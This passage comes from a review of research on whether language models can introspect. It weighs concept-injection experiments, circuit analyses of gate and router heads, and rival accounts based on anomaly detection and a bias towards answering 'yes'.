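The researchers conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, but not what it is. Continued injection makes the right word increasingly likely as the answer goes on, unless the model has already said "apple". Gemma's circuit fits this explanation, because evidence carriers for different concepts all act on the same gates. The carriers contain information about the concept, but a gate's low activity does not indicate which carriers caused it.

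The models may still retain some information about the concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues could identify some planted concepts from a Qwen model's scores after the injection had stopped. Lederman and Mahowald reply that such information can persist without reaching the process that detects the injection.

### Is a feature detector enough?

Singh and colleagues accept that some models can detect injections, but question what the detection consists of. Their crude rule, which triggers a report whenever the activations are large enough, could produce accurate reports caused by the internal state. But a feature following this rule would work just like one that responds to French text and makes French words more likely, and nothing in the model would represent the hidden state as a hidden state.

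They compare what is missing to reflection in programming languages. Every program uses the values in its memory, but a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. An accurate report does not show that a transformer has such descriptions of its hidden states.

Their own experiment tests a weaker requirement, that the reports are specific to injections. On some trials they left the activations alone but told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. The model then had to say whether the researchers had manipulated the text, its activations or neither. Llama 3.1 70B performed close to chance and mostly chose "activations", while Qwen3 32B strongly preferred "neither". Both models had distinguished injections from control trials when they had only two options.

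Singh and colleagues do not take this failure as proof that a model cannot monitor itself. A real monitor might detect that the sea is strongly represented in the model's activity without detecting whether a researcher or the prompt caused it. Passing the test would not prove that a model can monitor itself either, since a simple feature could respond to a side effect that only injections have.

The circuit studies make it unlikely that the models use the simplest feature detector, one that responds only to the size of a change. When Zou and colleagues injected random patterns of the same size, Qwen reported a position about as often as it did without an injection (3.4% compared with 3.3%), and the other two models did so less often than without one. Size also explained little of why the models located some concepts better than others. The main change in the gate heads' inputs was only 1.08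 to 1.22 times as large for well-located concepts as for the others, but the heads responded to it 1.2 to 1.8 times as strongly relative to its size.

However, the comparison with random patterns is biased towards the concepts. Zou and colleagues searched each model's vocabulary for the 300 concepts it located best and chose the layer and strength that worked best for concepts, but they did not select the random patterns. A fairer comparison would use words chosen at random.

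They also tested whether an unexpected word could cause the reports, by replacing one of the ten words with the concept word and leaving the activations alone. The models named its position in at most 11% of trials. This rules out the word's meaning as the cause, but it is weaker evidence against unexpectedness in general, because any particular word in a list of ten is hard to predict.

The reports could still come from a more complicated feature detector. Zou and colleagues argue that their circuit does more than translate a pattern into an answer, because the models mostly answer "none" when the router heads carry the position but the gate heads are off. But a burglar alarm can also have one circuit that controls whether it sounds and another that displays the room number, without representing its own states. Gemma's carriers and gates likewise show that the mechanism does more than push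 the model towards "yes", but they don't show that the model represents the injection as a fact about itself.

Zou and colleagues count anomaly detection as introspection if the report depends on the internal state through a path inside the model and is not a direct translation of the pattern. Singh and colleagues also require a representation of the state, so the two teams could agree on how the whole circuit works and still disagree about whether it counts as introspection.

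### Disturbed outputs

The forum post *Introspection or confusion?* suggests that an injection makes a model less certain and therefore less likely to answer "no", which would explain the reports without a mechanism for detecting injections. Another forum post, *Introspection or entropy?*, tests this idea on 14 open models.

On average, the injection shifted answers to the question about injected thoughts towards "yes" by only 0.013 logits more than it shifted answers to factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. This difference varied widely between models. The shift was 4.14 logits larger for the question about thoughts than for the factual questions in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, but 2.83 logits smaller in one with 32 billion.

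The shifts depended largely on how strongly the model favoured one answer before the injection. The stronger the preference, the further the model moved back towards the middle. On the post's question of whether the Earth is round, for example, several models moved away from "yes", which a general bias towards "yes" cannot explain. There were exceptions, such as a small Gemma model that moved further towards "yes".

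The post also reports an experiment with mismatched concepts, such as injecting "masquerades" and asking about "oceans". No model moved significantly further towards "yes" when the question named the injected concept than when it named a different one. The post treats this as evidence against introspection. Lederman and Mahowald's account predicts the same result, because they think the models detect only that something is unusual, but they count that detection as introspection.

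In a comment on the post, one of Pearson-Vogel's co-authors or colleagues on *Latent Introspection* objects that the injection continued while the models answered, which adds noise to the answer and makes the injected word more likely. The *Latent Introspection* experiments avoid both problems by stopping the injection before the question.

Lederman and Mahowald found little sign of a general bias towards "yes" on plain factual questions, but results on stranger questions were less clear. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at a setting where it reported injections in itself more often, it answered yes on 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and on 16.3% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still reported injections in itself more often than it answered yes to either of these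 questions, so a general tendency to say yes explains only part of the effect at such settings.

### How to tell the explanations apart

If an injection only makes a model less certain, it can shrink the gap between "yes" and "no" to zero but cannot reverse it. The model should then say yes at most about half the time. Macar and colleagues report a detection rate of 97% for "trees" in Gemma 3 27B, so lost certainty alone cannot explain that rate, although lost certainty combined with a push towards "yes" still could.

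A better test is to ask the model whether this is a control trial, so that it must answer "no" to report an injection. If the injection only made the model less certain, its answer would shift from a fairly confident "yes" to about even between "yes" and "no". If the injection triggered a detector that only promotes the word "yes", the model would still say "yes", incorrectly. If the model could flexibly use the signal as information that there was an injection, it would answer with a confident "no".

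*Introspection or entropy?* includes this question, but the results are inconsistent. Qwen 14B's answers shifted strongly towards "yes", and Mistral 123B's towards "no". Qwen 235B's answers also shifted towards "no", but so did its answers to unrelated questions.

Repeating the test on Gemma 3 27B while recording its gates would help. Many of the gates respond to text in or just before negative answers, so they may simply promote the word "no". If so, an injection would turn them down regardless of the question's wording, and the model would tend to get the reversed question wrong. The recordings could also show whether an injection turns down the same gates when the question is about the shape of the Earth.

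If the model answered the reversed question correctly, that would be evidence against a fixed link to one word, but not yet evidence that the model represents its own state. For that, Singh and colleagues would also want the signal to respond to other kinds of disturbance and affect other behaviour.

### Counterparts of the small networks' mechanisms

The small networks that bet on their answers used a comparator, which subtracts the network's output from its input. Gemma's gates are the closest equivalent in the studies discussed here, because they respond when activity departs from normal in either direction. But they seem to measure the departure from a baseline set by training rather than compare two representations of the same thing. A true comparator might explain why Claude Opus 4.1 disowned a word that Lindsey had written into its reply, but none of these studies has found the part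 of the model that would make the comparison.

The idea that language models have a counterpart to the flanker network's conflict signal is also only a suggestion. Injections often bring a model's scores for "yes" and "no" closer together, which resembles conflict between two responses. But the change in the scores affects the answer directly, and none of the studies discussed here has found a part of the model that detects this conflict and uses it.

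Transformers copy their own activations by design, through the residual stream and the stored results for earlier tokens. The router heads seem to rely on this copying, since an injection makes them attend more to the token just after the altered word. Premakumar's networks, however, learned to reproduce their own activations as a separate task. The studies discussed here have not yet found any part of an ordinary language model that has learned to do this, or a copied layer that serves as a self-model. Li and colleagues had to train a copy of a model to predict the effects of changing its activations.

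The best-supported parallel between the small agents and the language models is a state that an observer can read but the model does not use. Some of Wu and Xiao's agents carried clear information that noise had altered their message, but hardly ever responded to it. Lederman and Mahowald found something similar on trials where Qwen and Llama denied an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection, but it fell again in the last layers. The injection lowered this ratio on unrelated questions, so a general drift towards "yes" does not explain the rise.

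Zou and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they controlled which signals were present. When the router heads carried the position of an injection but the gate heads were off, the models answered "none" on 54–76% of injected trials. The models usually did not report the position even though it was available inside the network.

Ye's encoding gap is the reverse case. The network's predictions took its actions into account, although a probe found almost no trace of them. None of the studies discussed here reports such a gap in a language model. One would be hard to establish, because a failed probe may only mean that the researchers looked for the information in the wrong form.
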